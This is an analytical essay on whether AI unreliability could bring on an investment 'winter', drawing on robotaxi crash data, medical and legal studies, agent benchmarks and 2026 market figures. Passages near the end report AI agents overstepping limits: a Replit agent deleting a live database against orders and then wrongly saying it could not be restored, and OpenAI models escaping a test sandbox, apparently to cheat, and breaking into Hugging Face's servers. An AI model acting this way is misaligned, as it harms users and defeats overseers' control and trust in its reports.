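When Eden used driverless cars as his main example in 2023, investors had good reason to be discouraged. Ford had recently disbanded Argo AI, its joint venture with Volkswagen, because it did not expect a profit for several years (Michigan Public, 2024). Uber had sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its cars killed a woman in Arizona. Like other AI that needs human review, a driverless service needs many people to test the cars, deal with damage and help remotely when a car gets stuck, and Fortune (2024) attributes the closures partly to the cost of these staff.

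Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, never recovered from an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car then rolled 20 feet to the kerb, dragging her with it. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points out that a human driver would probably have stopped. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the accident, and fined it.

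General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending nearly $10 billion on the company since 2016. In a statement quoted in IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, it cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, but did not mention the accident. The reference to competition suggests that rivals were doing better. General Motors also stayed in the field, moving some of its effort to its continuing work on self-driving technology for private cars.

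The most successful rival was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). By November it operated in 15 American cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

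Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
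| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The improvement was largest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries instead of an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and a careful driver has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front.

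The human rates come from police reports and mileage records for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be roughly three quarters lower.

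The gap has also lasted as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over only 7.1 million miles.

#### Independent checks and criticism

Waymo has an interest in these results. The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, so the researchers read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 crashes.

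The comparison included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but did slightly worse than them in Austin, where it had driven very little. Only two of the 64 crashes were two-vehicle collisions in which the Waymo car hit the back of another vehicle.

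Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether somebody would have called the police is subjective. They also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Even if full cars had doubled the number of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been about 62% below the human rate.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, which have modern safety features. Better equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although some critics say that comparing Waymo's new cars with the average car mainly shows how well automatic braking works.

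Zipper also reported objections from researchers. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon argued that a company should restart its count of miles after every major software update, because the new version might be much worse. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted to know how often remote staff help the cars. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the reliability comes from the software. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan noted that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less.

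The evidence on Waymo's safety is weakest on deaths. Waymo's head of safety research accepts that the company has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. In about 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so Matthew Raifman of Berkeley observed that simple division makes Waymo look worse than people. But a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one in five chance of two or more fatal crashes over that distance.

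How safe Waymo looks also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi company. A New York report made that comparison and found that Waymo had serious crashes 1.5 times as often as the city's for-hire cars. That analysis was later retracted because of problems with the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record as "encouraging" but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers.

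This evidence covers only Waymo. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

#### The freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company stopped the service in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to change their software and returned to freeways in July. Three of its cars then entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

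California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and the company also stopped using freeways in other states. Nobody had been hurt in the Burlingame incident. The regulator was more concerned that the problem kept recurring after Waymo tried to fix it (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, and it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

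Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. Federal regulators reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

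These are the kind of systematic errors that worry safety engineers. A person who misreads a road closure makes one mistake, but every car with the same software may misread it. Henry Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or give up control are routine for people. A system can therefore crash much less often than human drivers and still fail where almost any human would succeed. The published crash rates do not show these failures, partly because they exclude freeways and partly because entering a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash.

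Waymo's record on ordinary streets supports Grunewald. Driving was Eden's best example of a job where AI could not reach the last nines of reliability, and Waymo now does it with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. The freeway ban shows that this reliability did not automatically carry over to a closely related task. Waymo took 11 years to open a public service and then expanded city by city, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Several investors lost patience first, as Eden had predicted.

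### Medicine

Screening for breast cancer is important work because a tumour missed at screening may not be found until it causes symptoms. In much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, and Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of that reading. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. The AI program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

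Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. In 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet on interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings.

| Result | Usual double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
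| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The radiologists who used AI also had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are therefore more informative. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

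A radiologist still looked at every image, so the program did not have to be right every time. Its main job was to pick out the images that were worth a second opinion. The same arrangement would have saved the invoice office money, but it works only if the risk scores separate easy cases from hard ones.

Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists on stored photographs but had more trouble in clinics. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to judge, often because the nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Some patients then had to make unnecessary trips to a specialist. The developers had measured the program's error rate only on images that were good enough to grade.

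In a later study of more than 7,600 Thai patients, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught 91% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, while specialists caught 85%. Their false alarm rates were about the same. The clinics had needed time to adapt to the system, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

People may also get worse at checking an AI's work as they use it more. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the centres had the tool. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, doctors in a hospital that relies on them to catch the program's mistakes will slowly start to miss more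 of them.

Overall, the medical evidence goes against the strong form of Eden's premise 1, because AI has helped with work where errors can kill. The evidence fits premise 11 better. The MASAI trial began in 2021, and its main results appeared nearly five years later.

### Law

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The case became famous, but similar cases followed. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings in which a court found that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases by November 2025 and about 1,200 by April 2026, many involving people who represented themselves.

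Courts have responded with heavier penalties. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge supervising part of the case ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. He wrote that their brief had half persuaded him until he looked up the decisions it cited and found that some did not exist. In *Johnson v. Dunn* the same year, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because she thought fines were not working.

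The growth of the database cannot show whether the tools have become less reliable, because more lawyers use them each year and more judges and opponents check for invented cases. American federal courts alone receive several hundred thousand new cases a year, so the known incidents are a tiny share of all filings. But nobody knows how many of those filings used AI.

In a controlled test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to 2024 versions of research tools that legal publishers had built for lawyers. The tools searched real case law before answering, but between 17% and 33% of their answers still contained false or misleading statements. Invented cases are the easiest kind of error to catch. Finding that a real case does not support the lawyer's point takes longer, because somebody has to read it.

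Lawyers keep using AI tools because they save a lot of time. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) asked 127 law students to do six realistic tasks with and without AI, and AI raised their productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks. The study tested two AI tools, and when students used the one that searched legal sources, their work contained about as many invented citations as it did without AI.

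If a brief contains 30 citations and a lawyer needs five minutes to check each, checking them takes two and a half hours. Using AI still saves time if it shortens the drafting by more than that. Most of the lawyers whom courts have punished skipped this check. Lawyers' use of AI therefore supports Grunewald's claim that people will use AI for valuable work before it is highly reliable. But Eden has a point about value, because the time lawyers have for checking limits how much work a firm can hand over to AI.

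### Software

Marcus predicted in 2023 that programmers would remain customers because they can find and fix errors. He was right, mostly because of practices that predate AI. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can undo a bad change. They run automated tests before a release, and a colleague often reads the change.

Code written by AI can pass a project's tests and still need work. In August 2025 METR examined code that an AI agent had written for 18 real tasks in large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, and a programmer would have needed about 26 minutes on average to fix it.

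Correcting AI's work can cancel out the time it saves, and people may not notice. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and the programmers knew their own code extremely well. When METR later tried to repeat the trial, many programmers did not want to do certain tasks without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret but suggests there is demand for the tools.

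The most serious failures happen when an agent can act outside these protections. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not restore the data, which was wrong, and Lemkin recovered it himself.

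Replit's CEO apologised, and the company began to separate the database an agent works on from the one customers use. Like a spending limit, this reduced the damage an error could do.

Software development is the clearest counterexample to Eden's premise 3. It is a large, well-paid field where AI's frequent errors turned out to be tolerable because developers had easy ways to catch them. Whether AI sales are large enough to repay investors is a separate question.

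### Paid remote work and business agents

Most other office work has no automatic tests. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested AI on such work with the *Remote Labor Index*, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include animation, architecture, game design and data analysis, and took people about 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

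The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Common faults included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish work. In early 2026 the best published score was about 4%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

At that time, the results supported Eden and Marcus, but they were mostly evidence about capability. An agent that fails 96% of projects because it cannot produce a usable animation has a different problem from one that usually succeeds but sometimes gives a wrong figure. The client would also notice most of the failures immediately, so the harm was small despite the high failure rate.

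Companies that use agents successfully tend to give them much smaller jobs. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 systems in detail for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the results. The builders said reliability was their greatest difficulty.

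Ten steps is a sensible limit between human checks because errors compound over longer tasks. Checking that often can keep an early mistake from ruining the rest of the task.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of its agents' actions and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic's own staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per coding session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agents succeeded more often on the hardest tasks. Anthropic sells these agents and used its own model to classify the actions, so the percentages are rough. Staff may also have stepped in less often because they had become less watchful.

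In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later Klarna's chief executive said that the emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. It kept the assistant for routine questions.

This pattern fits the slow-adoption view best. Companies use agents despite their mistakes, but only for tasks that are short, easy to reverse or easy to check. Eden's argument would become more convincing if agents never moved beyond such tasks.

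### Where unreliability kept AI out

Insurers have a direct financial interest in how often things go wrong. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

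Insurers can cope with frequent errors that happen independently, as car crashes mostly do. They are more afraid that a fault in one widely used model will cause thousands of claims on the same day. If insurers refuse to cover that risk, a business may avoid using AI for its most important work, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

The exclusions are weaker evidence of unreliability than they seem, because insurers also avoid risks they have no records of, and nobody has decades of claims data on language models. In 2025, a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, using policies developed by the company Armilla. Insurance could therefore become available one task at a time as claims records accumulate.

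OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct example. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because, in internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

A client can reject a bad report, but an agent that exceeds its instructions may have changed something before anyone looks at its work. More capable agents make this problem worse because they can do more with access they were not supposed to use. OpenAI has not published an error rate that would show how far the model was from being acceptable.

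The case supports Eden's premise 1, since a leading developer judged its own product too unreliable to sell. It supports the rest of his argument less, because OpenAI gave up the expected sales of only one model, at least for a time, and a developer that can measure such a fault may be able to reduce it in the next version. Grunewald would need to see fewer errors of this particular kind, which a higher score on ordinary tasks would not demonstrate.

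## Does the present period fit the winter pattern?

On 4 December 2026, Nvidia's shares closed 43% below their record high. Five weeks earlier, four of the largest buyers of AI chips had reported the highest quarterly investment in their history. These figures are conflicting evidence about whether a winter has begun or the boom is still growing. The table applies the nine questions from the earlier winters to this period.

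| Question | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did forecasts run far ahead of results? | For OpenAI's revenue, yes. For what the systems can do, apparently not |
| Do systems struggle outside the conditions their designers planned for? | Yes, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes |
| Could a few people withdraw a large share of the money? | Yes, the heads of four companies |
| Do buyers have a cheaper alternative? | Often, but it may be another company's AI model |
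| Have useful methods survived the cuts? | Too early to tell, because no large cuts have happened |
| Have companies invested heavily? | Yes, far more than in the 1980s |
| Has an industry of suppliers collapsed? | No, though some suppliers' shares have fallen steeply |
| Has interest in AI fallen? | Among investors, yes. Among users, no |
| Have errors driven customers away? | Not on a large scale, but most companies see no effect on their earnings |

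### Share prices

A gauge of semiconductor shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company in November and returned before the month ended. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value (HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*). His return didn't make any AI system more reliable, so share prices can move sharply for reasons unrelated to how well the technology works.

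Prices fell again on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also mentions a report that Nvidia would probably be late with a quarterly filing. The German investor page *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) compared the day's losses with each company's dependence on OpenAI.

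| Company | Change on 4 December | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% | Rents computing power to it |
| Oracle | −9.4% | Builds data centres for it |
| Nvidia | −7.8% | Makes chips for those data centres |
| Microsoft | −3.7% | Owns part of it |
| Alphabet | −2.2% | Competes with it |
| Meta | −0.3% | Has little to do with it |
| Anthropic | +4.1% | Is its closest rival |

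Investors bought shares in Anthropic, so they had probably not given up on AI. Many of them seem to have thought that OpenAI was losing business to a competitor, which would hurt OpenAI's suppliers but is not evidence that customers were abandoning the technology.

Share prices were also still fairly high. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at 6,721 on 17 December 2025, when the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025) described the same worries about debt and profits. On 4 December 2026 the index closed at 7,297, almost 9% higher. The main index of chip shares was still up 32% for the year.

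The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You proposed a stricter test for a crash in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the rest of the market. They counted a crash if those shares fell by at least 40% within the next two years. Of the 40 booms they found between 1926 and 2014, 21 ended in a crash. Returns after a boom were not unusually low on average, because some industries' shares kept rising.

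At their lowest point in November, Nvidia's shares were 49% below their record, a bigger fall than the 40% in the test. But the test is for a whole industry, and chip shares fell only 27%, though the two years are not over. Greenwood and colleagues also found that a crash was more likely when companies had issued many new shares during the boom. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

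### What fund managers think

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month. Its November survey ran from the 6th to the 12th and had 193 participants, who manage $526 billion, though only 169 answered the questions about the world economy (Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*).

One question was whether managers held a higher proportion of technology stocks than their benchmark index. In October, the percentage of managers who held more than the index exceeded the percentage who held less by 37 points. In November the gap fell to 12 points, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006. The percentage who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the percentage who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 points. The percentage who expected at least one of the largest builders of AI data centres to announce a spending cut within six months rose from 30% to 52%.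 Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist, wrote, "Euphoria on boom & AI over."

Enthusiasm had clearly fallen, but the managers were not preparing for a collapse. More of them were still overweight in technology shares than underweight. Only 3% expected a recession in the next year, and they kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash. Globes suggests they may have objected to the price of technology shares and the scale of the spending rather than lost faith in the technology.

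In the same survey a year earlier, in November 2025, fund managers said for the first time in 20 years that companies were investing too much, and they named an AI bubble as the greatest risk to the market (Exame's *Gestores reconhecem que empresas estão investindo além da conta em IA* (2025)). Spending then rose faster than before, so anyone who expected cuts soon because of those answers would have been at least a year too early. Fund managers can pressure a company by selling its shares, but they don't decide how much it builds.

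### Investment

The companies that do decide are mainly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows how their spending plans for all of 2026 changed.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
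|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total was slightly higher in July, before Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plan because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. That is a supply shortage rather than a lack of customers. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also found strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

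Some of the growth reflects higher prices for components such as memory chips, which raise reported investment without adding computing power. Meta raised its forecast in April mainly because of data centre construction and rising component prices, according to 劉 in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*. The growth may also be about to pause. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave at most about $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, roughly what they spent in the third.

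Alphabet told investors in April that its spending would rise "significantly" in 2027. Chip shares began to fall six months later, so the statement reflects Alphabet's plans before investors became nervous.

Grunewald counts a decline as a winter only if annual investment falls by at least half. For these four companies, that would mean a fall from about $730 billion to $365 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so even then they would be investing almost 50% more than in 2024. Many people would still call it a winter, because suppliers would have built factories and hired staff for twice the demand.

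Venture capital, which funds young private companies, comes closer to falling by half. The data firms that track it use different methods. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives figures from CB Insights, The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) uses Crunchbase, and ot.gr's *Venture Capitals* (2026) reports a count by the accounting firm KPMG. The first column of figures below is calculated from their nine-month totals.

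| Count | Quarterly average, January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, CB Insights | $196 billion | $103 billion | −47% |
| All companies, CB Insights | $256 billion | $187 billion | −27% |
| All companies, Crunchbase | $260 billion | $159 billion | −39% |
| All companies, KPMG | $279 billion | $171 billion | −39% |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of the 47% drop. Over the nine months, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, mostly in the first half of the year. In the third quarter, OpenAI raised only $10 billion, and Anthropic was not among the companies that raised the most. Other AI companies raised roughly $90 billion a quarter both before and after the end of June.

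Funding for AI start-ups in the third quarter of 2026 was, however, more than double that of the same quarter of 2025. Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026) cites a Crunchbase estimate that they raised $102 billion in the third quarter of 2026. For the third quarter of 2025, BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025) reported a Crunchbase estimate of $97 billion in total venture funding, of which about 46%, or about $45 billion, went to AI.

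None of these series has fallen by half, and all stop at the end of September, before the worst of the fall in share prices. The money has also gone to fewer companies. In the United States, investors put a record amount into start-ups in the first nine months of 2026 but made only about 4,700 deals, little more than half as many as in the same months of 2021 (Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026)). When so much of the total depends on a few companies, it can fall sharply because one funding round fails, even if the rest of the market is healthy, or stay high while other companies are short of money.

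### Revenue

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, according to the Hindustan Times article. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, which must therefore have been a little over $60 billion.

Annualised revenue is an estimate based on recent business, not the money a company earned over a year. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customers' recent usage, so a busy month can raise the figure. The figure is also unaudited. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it, although Reuters had itself reported $50 billion for September. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was reportedly $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate. In late September, Axios had put the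 annualised figure at nearly $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with any of these numbers.

The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the slowdown largely on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Customers may be disappointed in a new model because it makes too many mistakes, costs too much or is hardly better than the last one. Another problem was competition from Anthropic, which had moved ahead in tools for programming and office work. In August Reuters cited a source who said that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, though that figure is also unaudited.

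OpenAI's trouble resembles that of the Lisp machine makers, because its customers can switch to another company's model and keep using AI.

The comparison is less reassuring about profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some of their models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. OpenAI still has steep operating losses, far larger than Anthropic's. Marcus's warning about price competition fits these facts well, whatever the models' error rates are.

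### Use

American companies are adopting AI steadily but not very fast. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, 2026) discuss the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. When firms were asked the same question eight months apart, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22%. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years.

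People have taken up AI much faster than businesses have. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in nearly every type of department, fewer than one in ten companies used AI agents.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This 40% could include companies that use agents widely in only one department, so it does not contradict the lower figure. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%.

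The McKinsey result is the best current evidence for Eden's premise 4, that AI products earn too little to meet expectations. If agents saved large firms a lot of money, more firms should have noticed by now. But the result has at least two other explanations. A company that began using agents widely in the spring would have paid for software and training by August but might not have gained much yet. Savings can also be too small to show up in the accounts of a company with a billion dollars in revenue. Saving each of 5,000 employees an hour a week doesn't raise earnings unless the company cuts staff or finds more work to fill the time.

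Stanford's AI Index reports productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, where people can usually tell quickly whether the result is right. The effects were weaker or negative for work that requires more judgement. This fits the idea that the cost of finding errors limits what companies gain from AI. But judgement-heavy work may also be harder to reorganise, so the same result could support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

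### Progress in the models

In both earlier winters, researchers failed to deliver abilities that funders were waiting for. Measurements of today's best models show no sign of a similar failure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

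The index measures capability, not reliability, and the latest of these scores is from September, before GPT-6.2 disappointed customers.

The third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026, seems at first to contradict the index. AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

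That is close to Eden's premise 2 and to what Marcus says about pure scaling. But developers who reached one limit found another way to improve their models, and the panel did not conclude that progress was ending. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the last of the report's twelve main points is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. The panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising if that pace continues.

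Having models reason for longer may be more expensive for customers than training larger ones. A developer pays once to train a larger model and can spread that cost over every answer the model gives, but longer reasoning uses more computing power on every answer. If a model uses ten times as much computing power to halve its error rate, the improvement might be worth the price to a company that processes invoices but not to one that writes advertisements. The panel's point about reasoning therefore supports Eden's argument about profits more than his argument about errors.

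The panel also found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". Twenty years after Edison's first power station opened, no clear gain from electricity had appeared in productivity statistics either. But the panel considers today's investment larger and faster than in earlier booms, so investors have more to lose while they wait for returns.

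### Pauses without a precedent

In 2026, laboratories interrupted their own work because their systems did things that nobody had authorised. This differs from the earlier winters, when funders stopped paying for systems that did too little.

In July, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently trying to cheat on the test (Infobae, *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

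Anthropic had similar trouble when its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company said the trigger was an agent that had got round a restriction on internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

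The same concern kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. But OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 by November, so the pauses did not delay its products for long.

These events support Eden's premise 1, because staying within authorised limits is part of reliability, but they fit poorly with his account of what happens next. OpenAI's sales growth accelerated in the third quarter, when its models attacked Hugging Face and the company first paused training. Growth stopped later, after OpenAI released a product that customers found dull. Customers and investors thus seem to have cared more about a dull product than about the year's most dangerous failures.

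That could change if governments or voters intervene. Constantin mentions that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November elections. Investors also worried that Democratic victories would lead to more regulation. If laws or public opposition forced companies to build less, investment could fall a long way without anyone being disappointed in what AI can do.

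### How a crash could become a winter

In 1987 Jack Schwartz could end much of the American military's support for AI because he ran the office that paid for it. Nobody in government has that power over today's boom. The military's Strategic Computing Initiative had spent $100 million by 1985. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much, adjusted for inflation, about every three hours.

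The money now comes from company profits, from selling shares and from borrowing. A fall in share prices affects each of these differently.

Profits are the safest source of funding. A fall in Google's share price doesn't reduce its advertising income, so it can keep building if its managers want to. According to 劉, the large companies consider investing too little far more dangerous than investing too much. They would probably change their minds only if shareholders forced them to or if they stopped expecting customers to pay for the new capacity.

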